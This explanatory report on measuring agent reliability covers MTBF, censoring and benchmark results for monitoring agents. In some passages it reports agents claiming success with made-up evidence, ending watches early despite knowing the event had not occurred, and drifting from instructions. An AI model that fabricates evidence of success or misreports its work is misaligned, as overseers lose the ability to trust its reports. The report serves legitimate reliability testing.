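Lock-in is the most suitable of the three dates for MTBF. Before lock-in, the agent could still recover, and a recovered error would not have counted. After it, the agent can no longer do its job without help, so further hours should not count in its favor. Dating failures by their first observable sign would reward agents whose failures are hard to notice. If an agent locks in after 1,000 hours but shows no sign of it for another 500, its recorded time to failure would be 1,500 hours, even though the delay leaves the owner without a working service for longer. A failure with no observable sign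 would never be dated.

It may be impossible to say exactly when a mailbox agent with an expired login became unable to recover. In that case, the tester can use the time when the error began. This will make the MTBF too low, but evidence from coding agents suggests that the difference will often be small. When the tester knows only that the agent failed between two checks, the tester should log both times rather than guess a time between them.

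### The problem with hindsight

People can only identify lock-in afterwards, which is a serious weakness. Zhao and colleagues describe their errors as "only empirically unrecoverable", meaning that they never saw the agent recover, not that recovery was impossible. An agent stopped at step 27 might have corrected itself at step 40. A fixed waiting period makes this judgment more consistent, but people still have to choose its length.

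Annotators who know that a run failed will look for an error to explain it, and they may disagree about where the error began. When Wang and colleagues compared their own dates with those in an existing dataset, theirs were earlier in 37 of 88 runs. They had looked for the earliest error that led to the failure, whereas the dataset's annotators had looked for the step whose correction would have prevented it. Neither approach is clearly wrong, but a tester who switched from one to the other would change the date of many failures. Wang and colleagues also used Claude as their only annotator for each run, so some of the differences may be mistakes.

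The annotators in *Failure as a Process* agreed closely, which is reassuring, but the description of the procedure suggests that both started from the same AI draft, so some of the agreement may come from the draft. A more demanding check would be to have two people decide when each failure happened without using a draft, then calculate the MTBF separately from each person's dates.

Automatically dating an unrecoverable error during a run does not yet look reliable. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of 600 runs, without the outcomes, and asked whether each had already locked in. When the model said yes, it was right 82% of the time, but it identified only 18.2% of the cases where lock-in had occurred when given just the name of the task, and at most 28.8% when given the main requirements. A newer model might do better, and the improvement from adding the requirements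 suggests that a precise description of the monitoring agent's job would also help.

### How much the definition can change the number

*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) reports a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 6.73 seconds for a simulated multi-agent system. The simulation repeatedly searched a collection of news articles. It recorded a fault whenever the best result had a similarity score below 0.6 or when it introduced a random disturbance. It then chose one of four repairs: making a new plan, retrying the tool, returning to an earlier state or asking for simulated human approval.

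The system recovered from all 200 recorded faults, so under the rules above it made no unrecoverable errors, unless the 21 human approvals count as outside intervention. Counting only those approvals as errors would raise the MTBF to about 64 seconds. That would still be a doubtful use of the data, because the program picked each repair partly at random and not because the others had failed.

(Or also concludes that corrective action took up about 8% of the runtime. This does not fit the paper's own formula for uptime, which is MTBF divided by the sum of MTBF and recovery time. With a median recovery time of 6.21 seconds, the system was working normally for only about 52% of the time and recovering for the other 48%.)

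By contrast, Wu recorded 22 incidents over 55 days, or one every 60 hours, about 32,000 times as long as 6.73 seconds. The systems were very different, and 60 hours is not a proper MTBF either, since Wu left out crashes that were obvious at the time and included incidents in any of some 40 jobs. But much of the gap comes from what each author counted, because Wu would not have recorded a weak search result that the software fixes in six seconds.

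### A worked example with a degraded state

A **Markov chain** shows how the choice of definition changes the result for a single agent. In this model, the agent is always in one of a few states, and its chance of moving to another depends only on its current state. Here, a mailbox agent can be working, degraded (making errors it may recover from) or failed. The table gives invented probabilities for its state an hour later.

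| Current state | Working | Degraded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.979 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Degraded | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The agent has a 0.021 chance of leaving the working state each hour, so it works for an average of 1/0.021, or about 48 hours, before leaving that state. A tester who counted every departure as a failure would report this average.

To find the mean time to an unrecoverable error, let *w* be the expected number of hours until failure for an agent that is working now, and *d* the same for an agent that is degraded. In each case, one hour passes and the agent then continues from its new state:

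*w* = 1 + 0.979*w* + 0.02*d*

*d* = 1 + 0.5*w* + 0.45*d*

The solution is *w* ≈ 368 hours and *d* ≈ 336 hours. The mean time to failure is nearly eight times the 48-hour figure because the agent recovers from about 91% of its degraded periods (0.5/0.55). If each restart returns the agent to the working state, 368 hours is also its MTBF.

Of the 368 hours, the agent spends about 355 working and 13 degraded. Entering the failed state corresponds to lock-in. Dating each failure from the start of the final degraded period, rather than from lock-in, would reduce the mean by only about an hour, so the choice barely matters in this example.

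If a developer raises the agent's hourly chance of repairing itself from 0.5 to 0.7, while its chance of failing from the degraded state stays at 0.05, the mean time to failure rises to 440 hours. The average working period is still 48 hours, so a tester who counted every departure from the working state would see no improvement.

Faster recovery has a limited effect on the mean time to failure. When the degraded agent's chance of failure is 0.05, its chance of recovery can be at most 0.95, which would give a mean time to failure of 510 hours. Halving the chance of failure to 0.025 while leaving the chance of recovery at 0.5 would give about 532 hours.

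### Fitting a Markov chain to an agent's logs

In practice, the tester would have to estimate these probabilities. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, a method for fitting a Markov chain to agent logs. It works in four stages:

1. The software describes each step by features such as the tool used, whether it was a retry and any error code. It groups similar steps into states.
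2. It counts how often the agent moves from each state to every other state, and how often it ends in success or failure. It adds one to every count so that no transition has an estimated probability of zero.
3. It checks whether the chain fits. One test asks whether the agent's previous state helps to predict its next move, which would contradict the Markov assumption. Another compares the predicted and observed times to success.
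4. It calculates a margin of error for each probability.

A right-censored run contributes the transitions seen so far, but no ending.

The method performed well on artificial logs. For each of seven simulated agent designs, the researchers fitted a chain to 200 runs and predicted how the chance of success would grow with the number of steps in another 200. The largest error was 0.053. In a separate test on 15 sets of runs that violated the Markov assumption, the comparison of success times detected none of the violations, but the test of the previous state detected all of them, so it is important to use both. However, the artificial logs in the main test were generated by Markov chains, and the researchers do not claim that the logs of real agents would fit one.

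A monitoring agent has no final success state, so the tester would remove that state and compare times to failure instead. Adding one to every count could also cause a large error when failures are rare, so adding a much smaller number would be safer. If an agent spends 1,000 hours in the working state and fails directly from it once, the observed failure rate is 0.001 per hour. With three possible next states, the adjusted estimate is 2/1,003, or about 0.002, twice as high.

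Grouping steps by their features may also fail to separate the states that matter most. An agent that can't open the mailbox and reports no new messages could produce almost the same log as one watching an empty mailbox, so the software would probably put both in the same state. Someone would still need to compare the agent's reports with the actual messages and label some of the hours by hand.

### Does MTBF mean anything for an agent that repairs itself?

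Besides the difficulty of counting silent recoveries, the tianpan.co post that declares MTBF dead objects that an agent's failures are not independent. If a model misunderstands how a tool works, three retries may repeat the same mistake. The post also warns that the system may have been getting worse for weeks before the MTBF changes. In its example, a team's agents succeeded 98% of the time and had a steady tool error rate of 0.3%, but used four times the planned number of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for).

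An MTBF that counts only unrecoverable errors leaves out silent recoveries, so it is best to report repair effort separately. In the Markov example, the owner would learn that the agent goes wrong about every 48 hours of working time and needs help about every 368 hours. The two figures measure different things, and both are meaningful. Counting every error would give a poor picture of how well agents work, since Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs included at least one error from which the agent recovered. For repair effort, the post suggests measuring the extra tool calls and tokens behind each success and the number of recovery attempts, which would be useful alongside an MTBF.

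The reply also answers part of the objection about independence. Three failed retries with the same cause are one unrecoverable error, so they don't distort the count. But a misunderstanding that survives a restart, perhaps in the agent's notes, would still violate the assumption that runs are independent.

It is also unclear who should decide whether a repair has worked. The agent's own report is weak evidence. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after lock-in. Checking the result directly, as the post recommends, is more reliable, but for a mailbox agent this requires a person or another system to read the mailbox.

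Repairs can also leave damage. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An MTBF based on whether the agent resumed work would not count any damage the agent did in the meantime.

Finally, nobody seems to have shown how well repair effort predicts unrecoverable errors. The post plausibly claims that recovery attempts increase before success rates fall, but provides no data. Frequent repairs may not always be a bad sign, because Duan and colleagues found that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. If two mailbox agents have the same MTBF and one repairs itself ten times as often, that agent will probably cost more to run, but it is hard to say whether it is also closer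 to failing.

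## Choosing the clock and setting up the runs

A monitoring agent spends most of its time waiting, so its operating time could mean the whole period it is on duty or only the minutes when it is active. This choice alone can change its MTBF by a factor of 20.

### Four clocks for the same agent

According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default and prompts it to read a checklist and raise anything that needs attention. Suppose a mailbox agent on this schedule works for 90 seconds each time it wakes and sleeps the other 95% of the time. Over 6,000 hours, it wakes 12,000 times, makes four calls to its language model each time, receives 90 messages that it should report, and makes six unrecoverable errors.

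| Clock | Total during the test | Average per failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 6,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Active time | 300 hours | 50 hours |
| Model calls | 48,000 | 8,000 |
| Events that needed a response | 90 | 15 |

The MTBF is 20 times longer by calendar time than by active time, although the agent and its six failures are the same.

Calendar time is the best choice for an owner who wants to know how often the agent will need repair. It should include the hours the agent is asleep, because a login can expire or a scheduler can stop during them, but it should exclude downtime. However, an agent can get a better calendar-time figure by doing less. A mailbox agent that woke once a month would have few chances to go wrong, but it would report most deadlines too late. A calendar-time MTBF therefore needs a stated response time, such as one hour, and an agent that keeps sleeping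 past it has failed.

Active time is better for predicting what will happen if the agent moves from a quiet mailbox to one that keeps it busy all day. However, it favors slow models, because a model that takes twice as long to process the same messages accumulates twice as much active time between failures. Counting model calls avoids this and suits a developer comparing models in the same wrapper. Counting events suits an owner deciding whether the agent can handle a mailbox with ten times as many deadlines. But the event count doesn't rise in a week without events, so a login that expires that week adds a failure but no exposure.

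A tester can find out which clock suits the failures by changing how often the agent wakes. Suppose the agent fails 1.0 times per 1,000 calendar hours when it wakes twice an hour, and 1.6 times when it wakes four times an hour. If the risks add up, each hourly waking contributes 0.3 failures per 1,000 hours, and the remaining 0.4 come from causes unrelated to waking, such as expired logins. With one waking an hour, the rate would be 0.7 and the MTBF about 1,430 hours. Active time would have been the natural clock if doubling the wakings had doubled the failure rate, and calendar time if it had made no difference. The tester would need many failures at each setting to estimate these rates well.

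### Ten-minute watches on simulated websites

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 100 monitoring tasks in ten simulated web environments, modeled on products such as Gmail, Slack and Spotify. Each environment plays a scripted series of events over ten minutes, whatever the agent does. In 38 tasks, the agent only has to notice something, such as a share price reaching $500, and tell the user. In 42, it has to do more, such as opening each chat to look for an attachment or applying for a job. In the other 20, called no-operation tasks, the awaited event never happens.

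The no-operation tasks discourage guessing. An agent that always announced the event after nine and a half minutes would be right on most of the tasks that only require noticing, but it would fail every no-operation task by ending its watch too early.

The researchers tested GPT-5.4 at its low reasoning setting, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5:9B, a small model they ran on their own hardware. They gave each model one of two tools for waiting. The sleep tool pauses the agent for the number of seconds the agent chooses. The wait-for-condition tool takes a description such as "a new email to arrive", compares the page's text with an earlier copy once a second, and prompts the model to judge whether any new change meets the description.

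| Model and tool | All tasks passed | No-operation tasks passed | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait for condition | 75% | 95% | $0.23 | 52 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, sleep | 68% | 70% | $1.17 | 42 seconds |
| GPT-4o, wait for condition | 48% | 95% | $0.13 | 23 seconds |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 46% | 100% | $0.29 | 49 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5:9B, wait for condition | 48% | 95% | $0.01 | 60 seconds |
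| Qwen 3.5:9B, sleep | 49% | 95% | $0.02 | 124 seconds |

Reaction time is the delay between the event and the end of the agent's work, on tasks that it passed.

The sleep tool cost about twice as much as the other tool with the two weaker models and five times as much with GPT-5.4. Agents that had it often slept for only five to ten seconds, or not at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls per task with the sleep tool and 6 with the other, which is a reason to be wary of measuring the time between failures in calls. If both versions failed equally often per hour, the one with the sleep tool would appear to go about three times as long between failures.

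GPT-5.4 failed six of the 20 no-operation tasks with the sleep tool and one with the wait-for-condition tool. Maldaner and colleagues found that it sometimes acknowledged that the event hadn't happened but ended its watch anyway. In an open-ended watch, that would be an unrecoverable error unless the wrapper restarted the agent. On the 42 tasks that required more than noticing the event, however, GPT-5.4 did better with the sleep tool, passing 60% compared with 50% with the wait-for-condition tool.

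GPT-4o passed every no-operation task with the sleep tool, but only 14% of the tasks that required it to do more than notice an event. An agent passes a no-operation task if it never opens the form for contacting the user, so an agent that froze in the first minute would apparently pass too. These tasks can therefore detect an agent that gives up or raises false alarms, but not one that has stopped working without any visible sign.

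The researchers then slowed the events to a quarter of their normal speed, so that tasks lasted up to 40 minutes, and tested GPT-5.4 again. Its success rate fell from 75% to 69% with the wait-for-condition tool and from 68% to 56% with the sleep tool. The median cost was $0.48 with the wait-for-condition tool and $4.65 with the sleep tool, and one task with the sleep tool cost $31.15. GPT-5.4 still reacted faster with the sleep tool, with a median of 39 seconds against 55.

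The slower tasks contained the same events, so success rates should have stayed about the same if failures depended only on the number of events. A six-point drop on 100 tasks could easily be chance. The twelve-point drop is more suggestive, especially since most failures with the sleep tool came from stopping too early. Waiting itself probably carried a risk, which supports measuring exposure in time.

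### Simulated weeks

*ReLiveGym* has eight tasks that replay real news, market prices, company filings and Reddit posts on a simulated clock. All of the data dates from March 2026 or later, so the models could not have learned it in training.

| Task | Simulated length | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout news detection | 4 weeks | Send an alert before a prediction market's price jumps |
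| Forecast portfolio | 31 days | Keep forecasts for 60 questions up to date |
| Resolution detection | 45 days | Notice when events have settled a question |
| Popularity prediction | 30 days | Recommend new posts that will attract many comments |
| Daily digest | 30 days | Deliver ten popular posts every day |
| Market price check | 14 days | Report three prices every hour |
| Web filing tracking | 2 months | Enter new filings from 33 companies on a website |
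| Web broker operations | 14 days | Place protective orders and answer margin calls on time |

The researchers tested eight inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, MiniMax and DeepSeek. They left out stronger models where a cheaper one from the same family already used up $20 in a single run. They also compared three ways of waking the agent:

- The agent chooses how long to sleep.
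- The agent writes a small program that watches for a condition and then hands back control.
- A fixed schedule wakes the agent, which can add wakings of its own.

Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 42% on the daily digest when it chose how long to sleep, 82% when it wrote a program and 96% on the fixed schedule. The fixed schedule also usually beat self-chosen sleep on the two tasks that required a web browser, where agents that chose their own sleep sometimes skipped entire days. But it did worse on forecasting, because agents woke more often and kept pushing their forecasts towards certainty.

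Some agents deviated from their instructions after a period of normal work. The clearest case is the Haiku run that slept for three weeks after a good first week. In another run, the agent woke on its fixed schedule but chose to wait for more comments and missed its notifications. Other agents went wrong from the beginning. One run with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-plus woke only every 12 hours to look for popular posts and scored 5.5 out of 100, compared with 38 for runs that woke every six hours. Another Qwen run did nothing each time it woke.

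The researchers also measured how much of the variation in scores came from the model, the way of waking and chance differences between repeated runs. Among the five strongest models on each of the eight tasks, differences between repeated runs were always the largest source. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna averaged 68% on the hourly price check when it chose its own sleep times, with a standard deviation of 43 points, and 99% on the fixed schedule, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Each combination had only three to six runs, so the standard deviations are rough.

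Part of this variation comes from individual decisions, such as whether to send one alert, and would average out in a longer test. The rest comes from habits that last for an entire run, such as sleeping too long, so a tester may learn more from a new run than from another month of the same one.

### No failure rate in either benchmark

Neither benchmark reports failures per unit of time. SentinelBench measures success, completion time, reaction time, token use and cost. The closest figure in ReLiveGym is the share of the simulated period that a run completed before its budget ran out, but running out of money only ends the observation and isn't an error by the agent.

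The scores can't simply be converted into an MTBF. In a test with thirty daily digests, an agent that missed three scattered days and one that stopped for good after day 27 would both score 90% if their other digests were perfect, but only the second made an unrecoverable error.

The no-operation tasks allow a rough calculation. Each lasts at most ten and a half minutes, including a 30-second grace period, so 20 of them provide at most 3.5 hours of operation. GPT-5.4 failed six times with the sleep tool, so its MTBF with that tool was at most 35 minutes on these tasks. It failed only once with the other tool, which is too little evidence for a useful estimate.

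### A few long runs or many short ones

A tester could collect 6,000 hours by running one agent for 250 days or 25 copies for ten days each. If the hazard rate is constant and the runs are independent, both tests provide the same information. But ten-day runs can't reveal a problem that begins in the third week, such as a file of notes that has become too long or confusing. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that an agent's risk of failure per step rises as it takes more steps. If monitoring agents behave the same way, short runs will make them look more reliable than they are.

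One very long run has the opposite weakness, because it shows the tester only one start. The agent might adopt a bad habit on its first day, as some agents did in ReLiveGym, or happen to avoid one.

Several long runs are usually the best compromise. If the owner plans to restart the agent every two weeks with an empty file of notes, two-week runs are long enough. Without planned restarts, it is harder to say when to stop. Stopping when the agent's context window (the amount of text its model can take in at once) is full could miss later failures. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), where agents ran a simulated vending machine business, performance generally stalled well after the agents' memory was full. Even the most capable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had runs that failed badly. Newer models may last longer, but they could still fail in the same delayed way.

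It also helps to start the copies on different dates. Otherwise, an outage at the mail provider could stop every copy on its 12th day, and the tester might conclude that agents tend to fail at that age.

### Replayed events and a faster clock

With replayed events, every agent faces the same messages and the tester knows the right answers. The tester can also skip idle time. In ReLiveGym, the clock moves only while the agent waits, so a mailbox agent that is active 5% of the time would finish thirty simulated days in about 36 hours. Skipping idle time preserves the order and content of the events, the agent's growing notes and its decisions about when to wake.

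A clock that ignores the model's response time can hide the effects of slow thinking. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on time-sensitive tasks in simulated phone apps, first counting response time and then ignoring it. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting passed none of the tasks when response time counted and 34.4% when it didn't. Claude 4 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. ReLiveGym ignored response time because its agents act rarely over several weeks. Ignoring it is reasonable for a mailbox agent that has an hour to report a deadline, but not for an agent that has to catch a server fault within seconds.

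The solution is to move the simulated clock forward by the time the model actually takes, as Froger and colleagues did in their main tests. They paused the clock during outages and rate limits, which makes the comparison between models fairer, but a real mailbox keeps receiving messages while the model is unavailable.

Playing events faster, unlike skipping idle time, gives the model less time to respond. At double speed in SentinelBench, an event due after 30 seconds arrives after 15, but the model runs no faster. Maldaner and colleagues also point out that browsers rely on the current time to verify security certificates and display labels such as "posted 5 minutes ago." A faster simulation would therefore need every program to follow the same clock.

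The most serious distortion is that a replay leaves out failures that come with the passage of real time, such as expired logins and software updates. In the earlier example, these caused 0.4 of the 1.0 failures per 1,000 hours, so a replay would give an MTBF of about 1,670 hours instead of 1,000.

Testers can put some of these hazards back. ReLiveGym's price check includes nine incidents at data providers, modeled on the exchanges' published records of outages and maintenance. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026), a study of how agents cope with the platforms that host them, tested 12 agent systems by deliberately causing seven kinds of platform event. But testers can script only the problems they think of. In the assistant that Wu studied, a monitoring script stopped for seven days because a text-processing tool on the Mac that ran it couldn't handle certain characters, which hadn't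 been a problem on the Linux system where Wu developed the software.

Replay is therefore most useful for comparing agents. An MTBF that an owner will rely on should come at least partly from live runs. The tester can let a copy of the agent read the real mailbox but block it from sending or deleting anything, although this won't test those actions.

### Planted events

During a live run, a mailbox agent may be silent because no deadlines have arrived or because it has failed. Regular status signals solve only part of this problem. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) proposes a standard for such signals in which a server marks an agent as unreachable if it receives no signal for 2.5 times the agent's usual interval, or 75 minutes for an agent that reports every 30 minutes. The proposal treats agents that keep reporting but are hung or compromised as a separate problem.

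A **planted event** is one the tester creates to check the agent's response. For example, the tester might send the mailbox a message that mentions a contract deadline. If the agent doesn't report it in time, the tester sends another. If the agent reports the second message correctly, the first was probably an isolated miss. If it keeps missing them until the waiting period ends, it has made an unrecoverable error.

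*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) recommends a similar check for workplace agents. Owners would run representative prompts, compare the answers with what they expect, and verify both the last successful run and the path by which notifications reach people.

If the tester plants one event a day, an average of about 12 hours pass between a silent failure and the next check, which matters little if the MTBF is 1,000 hours. With one event a week, the average delay is 84 hours, and a tester who dated failures by these weekly checks would overestimate the MTBF by about 8%.

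Planting deadline messages more often would show more precisely when the agent failed, but it could also change the agent's behavior. Regular deadlines might remind the agent of its job and make it more reliable than it would be in a quiet mailbox. The agent might also learn to recognize the planted messages, so it is sensible to vary their wording and timing. It is also sensible to include messages that look like deadlines but need no report, because an agent that reported everything would otherwise pass.

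The tester should also test the checks. Wu deliberately broke parts of the assistant to see whether its automatic checks would detect the damage, and found that 67 of them had run no code for months while recording a pass each time. For a mailbox agent, the tester could cancel one copy's login and confirm that the next planted message exposes the failure. The tester could also add a misleading entry to the agent's notes, since Ding and colleagues found that existing benchmarks almost never measure recovery from a bad memory. The MTBF should exclude failures that the tester causes on purpose.

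### Freezing the model version

The provider may replace the model during a test that lasts several months. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) cites research in which changes to a model's version or settings disrupted previously stable behavior. The tester should request a specific version of the model, rather than a name that always points to the newest one, and keep the wrapper, instructions, tools and waking schedule the same. If any of these changes, the tester should start a new count, as after a software fix.

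Freezing the version means the test won't include failures that upgrades cause, though most owners will eventually upgrade. An owner could test an upgrade separately by giving the new model a copy of the old agent's notes and sending it planted events before the switch. The frozen version may also be out of date by the time a long test ends. Running more copies in parallel would finish the test sooner, but each run might then be too short to show failures that take weeks to develop.

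## How to treat runs that are still running

Most copies of a reliable monitoring agent will still be working when the test ends, and the estimated MTBF can vary severalfold depending on how the tester counts these right-censored runs.

### Completion and censoring

Once an agent completes a bounded task, such as submitting a working code fix, it can no longer fail at that task. Statisticians call completion a **competing outcome** because it happens instead of failure. An open-ended monitoring task has no such outcome because it is never completed.

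Two agents with the same hazard rate can fail in different shares of their runs, depending on how else those runs can end. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a formula for runs that can end in several ways. If the chance of each ending stays constant, the share of runs that eventually fail is the hazard of failure divided by the combined hazard of all the endings. For example, if a coding agent has a 1% chance of failing and a 9% chance of finishing in each hour, 10% of its runs will end in failure. A mailbox agent with the same hourly chance of failing but no task to finish has a 63% chance of failing within 100 hours, and it will eventually fail unless someone stops it first.

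A tester can also treat a completed run as censored at the length of the task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* did this with its 20-step marshmallow test. Of 84,540 runs, 82.4% reached the end without claiming the early reward, and the researchers right-censored them at step 20. These agents had finished the task, because reaching the end earned them a larger reward. The resulting survival curve can describe only those 20 steps. The agents also knew from their instructions how long they had to wait. Bouke points out that if an agent knows its limit, its hazard may depend on how much of the limit remains, so results at one limit may not apply at another.

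Time-horizon data contain even less information, because they record only whether each run succeeded. A failed run went wrong at some unknown point before the end of the task. Ord treated METR's success rates at different task lengths as a survival curve. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such a curve can't reveal how the hazard changes during a run, because METR never observes the same task at two lengths. In one example, tasks with falling, constant and rising hazards all produce exactly the same curve. Logs of monitoring agents are more useful because they can show when each failure happened.

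Data on how long agents work in practice can also combine runs that ended for different reasons. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. This isn't a median survival time, because none of the three endings is necessarily a failure.

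### Ten runs and three failures

In a hypothetical test, a tester starts ten copies of a mailbox agent on different days and analyzes all of them on the same date. Three copies have failed, after 120, 310 and 450 hours. The other seven are still working, after 200, 260, 400, 500, 600, 720 and 720 hours. The tester does not restart the copies that failed.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
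| Average only the failed runs | 880 / 3 | 293 hours |
| Count the running copies as failed today | 4,280 / 10 | 428 hours |
| Divide exposure by failures | 4,280 / 3 | 1,427 hours |

The first two results are too low for the same reasons as in the earlier ten-copy example. Neither could exceed 720 hours, the length of the longest run, even if the agent's true MTBF were ten years.

*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), a proposal for predicting agent failures, states the basic rule that testers must not discard the survival time of systems that haven't failed yet. The third method, which gives the MTBF, follows this rule. The rule also applies when an owner keeps restarting a single agent, so the hours since the latest restart count toward the exposure even though that run hasn't failed yet.

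The 1,427-hour estimate has a wide margin of error because it is based on only three failures, and it will change as the copies continue running. Suppose the tester checks again 100 hours later and finds that the 600-hour copy failed at hour 640, while the other six are still working. The copies have added 640 hours of exposure and one failure, so the MTBF falls to 4,920/4, or 1,230 hours.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

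The **Kaplan–Meier estimator** calculates the survival function without assuming a constant hazard. At each failure, the tester finds what share of the copies still under observation survived, then multiplies these shares together.

| Time of failure | Copies at risk | Share that survived | Estimated *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 310 hours | 7 | 6/7 | 0.90 × 6/7 = 0.77 |
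| 450 hours | 5 | 4/5 | 0.77 × 4/5 = 0.62 |

All ten copies reached 120 hours, and one failed. By hour 310, seven remained at risk, because one had failed and the tester had no further observations of the copies aged 200 and 260 hours. By hour 450, five remained, because a second copy had failed and observations of another had ended at 400 hours.

A running copy therefore counts for as long as the tester has observed it, then drops out without lowering the curve. This assumes that the copies that drop out would fail at the same rate as those that remain. The assumption is reasonable if the 200-hour copy is younger only because the tester started it later, but less so if the tester had improved the instructions in the meantime.

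After the third failure, the curve stays at 0.62 until the last observation at 720 hours. It never falls to 0.5, so the tester can report only that the estimated median survival time is more than 720 hours. A constant hazard with an MTBF of 1,427 hours would imply a median of about 989 hours, but no copy has run for that long.

The second analysis, 100 hours later, gives a median for the first time. Only three copies are at risk at hour 640, so a single failure lowers the curve from 0.66 to 0.44 and puts the median at 640 hours. The MTBF changes much less. The curve's earlier values also change slightly, because the copy that was 260 hours old in the first analysis has now passed hour 310.

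The median survival time also couldn't be estimated in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, since only about 18% of the runs failed within 20 steps. Its overall results nevertheless list a median of 17 steps, which the text describes as the median among the runs that failed. This is like reporting 310 hours, the median of the three failures, as the mailbox agent's median survival time. The study's restricted mean of 16.47 steps also seems too low, because the runs that lasted all 20 steps would contribute about 16.5 steps to that average even before the failed runs were counted. The researchers numbered the steps from 0 to 19, which may explain the discrepancy.

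### Timeouts and unrecoverable states

A run that reaches the end of the test may already have failed. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) separates working runs from failed ones in tests of four AI models controlling a robot arm that moved objects such as batteries and towels from one bin to another. If time ran out while the robot still had objects to move, Arkhangelskiy censored the attempt because the model "was working when we stopped watching it." If the robot had dropped an object outside the workspace, more time would not have helped, so Arkhangelskiy recorded the attempt as one that had ended and would never succeed.

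The event in Arkhangelskiy's survival analysis is success, whereas for a monitoring agent it is failure, but the distinction still applies. A mailbox agent that is still working when the test ends is censored, while one that has lost its login has already failed. If one of the two 720-hour copies turns out to have lost its login at hour 500, the test has four failures in 4,060 hours, and the MTBF falls from 1,427 to 1,015 hours.

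Arkhangelskiy is less consistent about this distinction when calculating the mean time between failures or assists. The formula divides the average time per operation, capped at the time limit, by the share of operations that the robot didn't complete within the limit. That share includes slow attempts as well as dropped objects. The calculated mean rises with a longer time limit, perhaps partly because slow attempts have more time to succeed.

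A similar formula works well for a monitoring agent if the share of failures comes from the Kaplan–Meier curve. The mailbox agent's restricted mean survival time, which is the area under its curve up to 720 hours, is about 566 hours. About 38% of copies fail by 720 hours, and 566/0.38 is roughly 1,480 hours. An owner could expect this MTBF when restarting each copy after a failure or after 720 hours, whichever comes first, if each restart makes the agent as good as new. The formula doesn't require a constant hazard.

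### Administrative and informative stops

An **administrative stop** ends every run on a date chosen in advance. **Informative censoring** occurs when observation ends for a reason connected with how close the run was to failing. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) states that censoring is harmless when, for a given task, the time when the tester stops a run is independent of the time when its outcome would have become clear. A fixed limit on steps meets this condition, but a supervising program that stops runs because they seem likely to fail does not.

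Raghu and colleagues applied this rule to 500 runs of a simulated online shopping task. The agent finished in 163 runs. Another 145 reached the step limit, and the researchers kept these as censored runs. They excluded the remaining 192, which stopped when the wrapper couldn't read the agent's output, because malformed output probably goes with a lower chance of success.

Keeping the 145 censored runs was important because they averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the runs that finished. Raghu and colleagues wanted to judge an agent's forecasts of its own success, and leaving out the other 192 runs may be acceptable for that purpose. Leaving them out of an MTBF calculation would be a serious mistake, because these stops are failures unless the wrapper restarts the agent.

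### An operator stops an agent that looks unwell

Suppose the owner of the 400-hour copy in the example switched it off because its reports had become vague. This counts as a failure under the rules for unrecoverable errors if the copy was already doing its job wrongly and needed a person to repair it. But the owner may have acted on a suspicion, before anyone could establish whether it had failed.

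If an owner switches off a copy at 400 hours because it seems more likely to fail than the others, treating the stop as ordinary censoring probably makes the MTBF too high. The Kaplan–Meier calculation would assume that this copy had the same prospects as the other copies that reached 400 hours. If every owner switched off agents just before they failed, the test would record no failures.

Such stops may be common. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons for 500,000 user interruptions of Claude Code. In 32% of cases, the user wanted to supply missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive." In only 7% had the user received enough help to continue on their own. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of the agent's turns and new users 5%, so the same agent could produce different data with a different owner. However, coding sessions are much shorter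 than the run of an agent that watches a mailbox, and owners of monitoring agents may have other reasons for stopping them.

The simplest remedy is to calculate the MTBF twice. Counting the 400-hour copy as censored gives 1,427 hours, and counting it as a failure at hour 400 gives 4,280/4, or 1,070 hours. The extra failure also lowers the end of the Kaplan–Meier curve from 0.62 to 0.51. If both results lead to the same decision, the tester doesn't need to know what would have happened to that copy.

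A better remedy is for the owner to switch off the suspect agent and run a copy with the original's notes and recent history, plus read-only access to the mailbox. Raghu and colleagues use a similar idea when they define an agent's true chance of success partway through a task as the share of many continuations from that point that succeed. A medical researcher can't copy a patient who leaves a trial. Even with read-only access, seeing whether and when the copy fails is better evidence than guessing what the original would have done.

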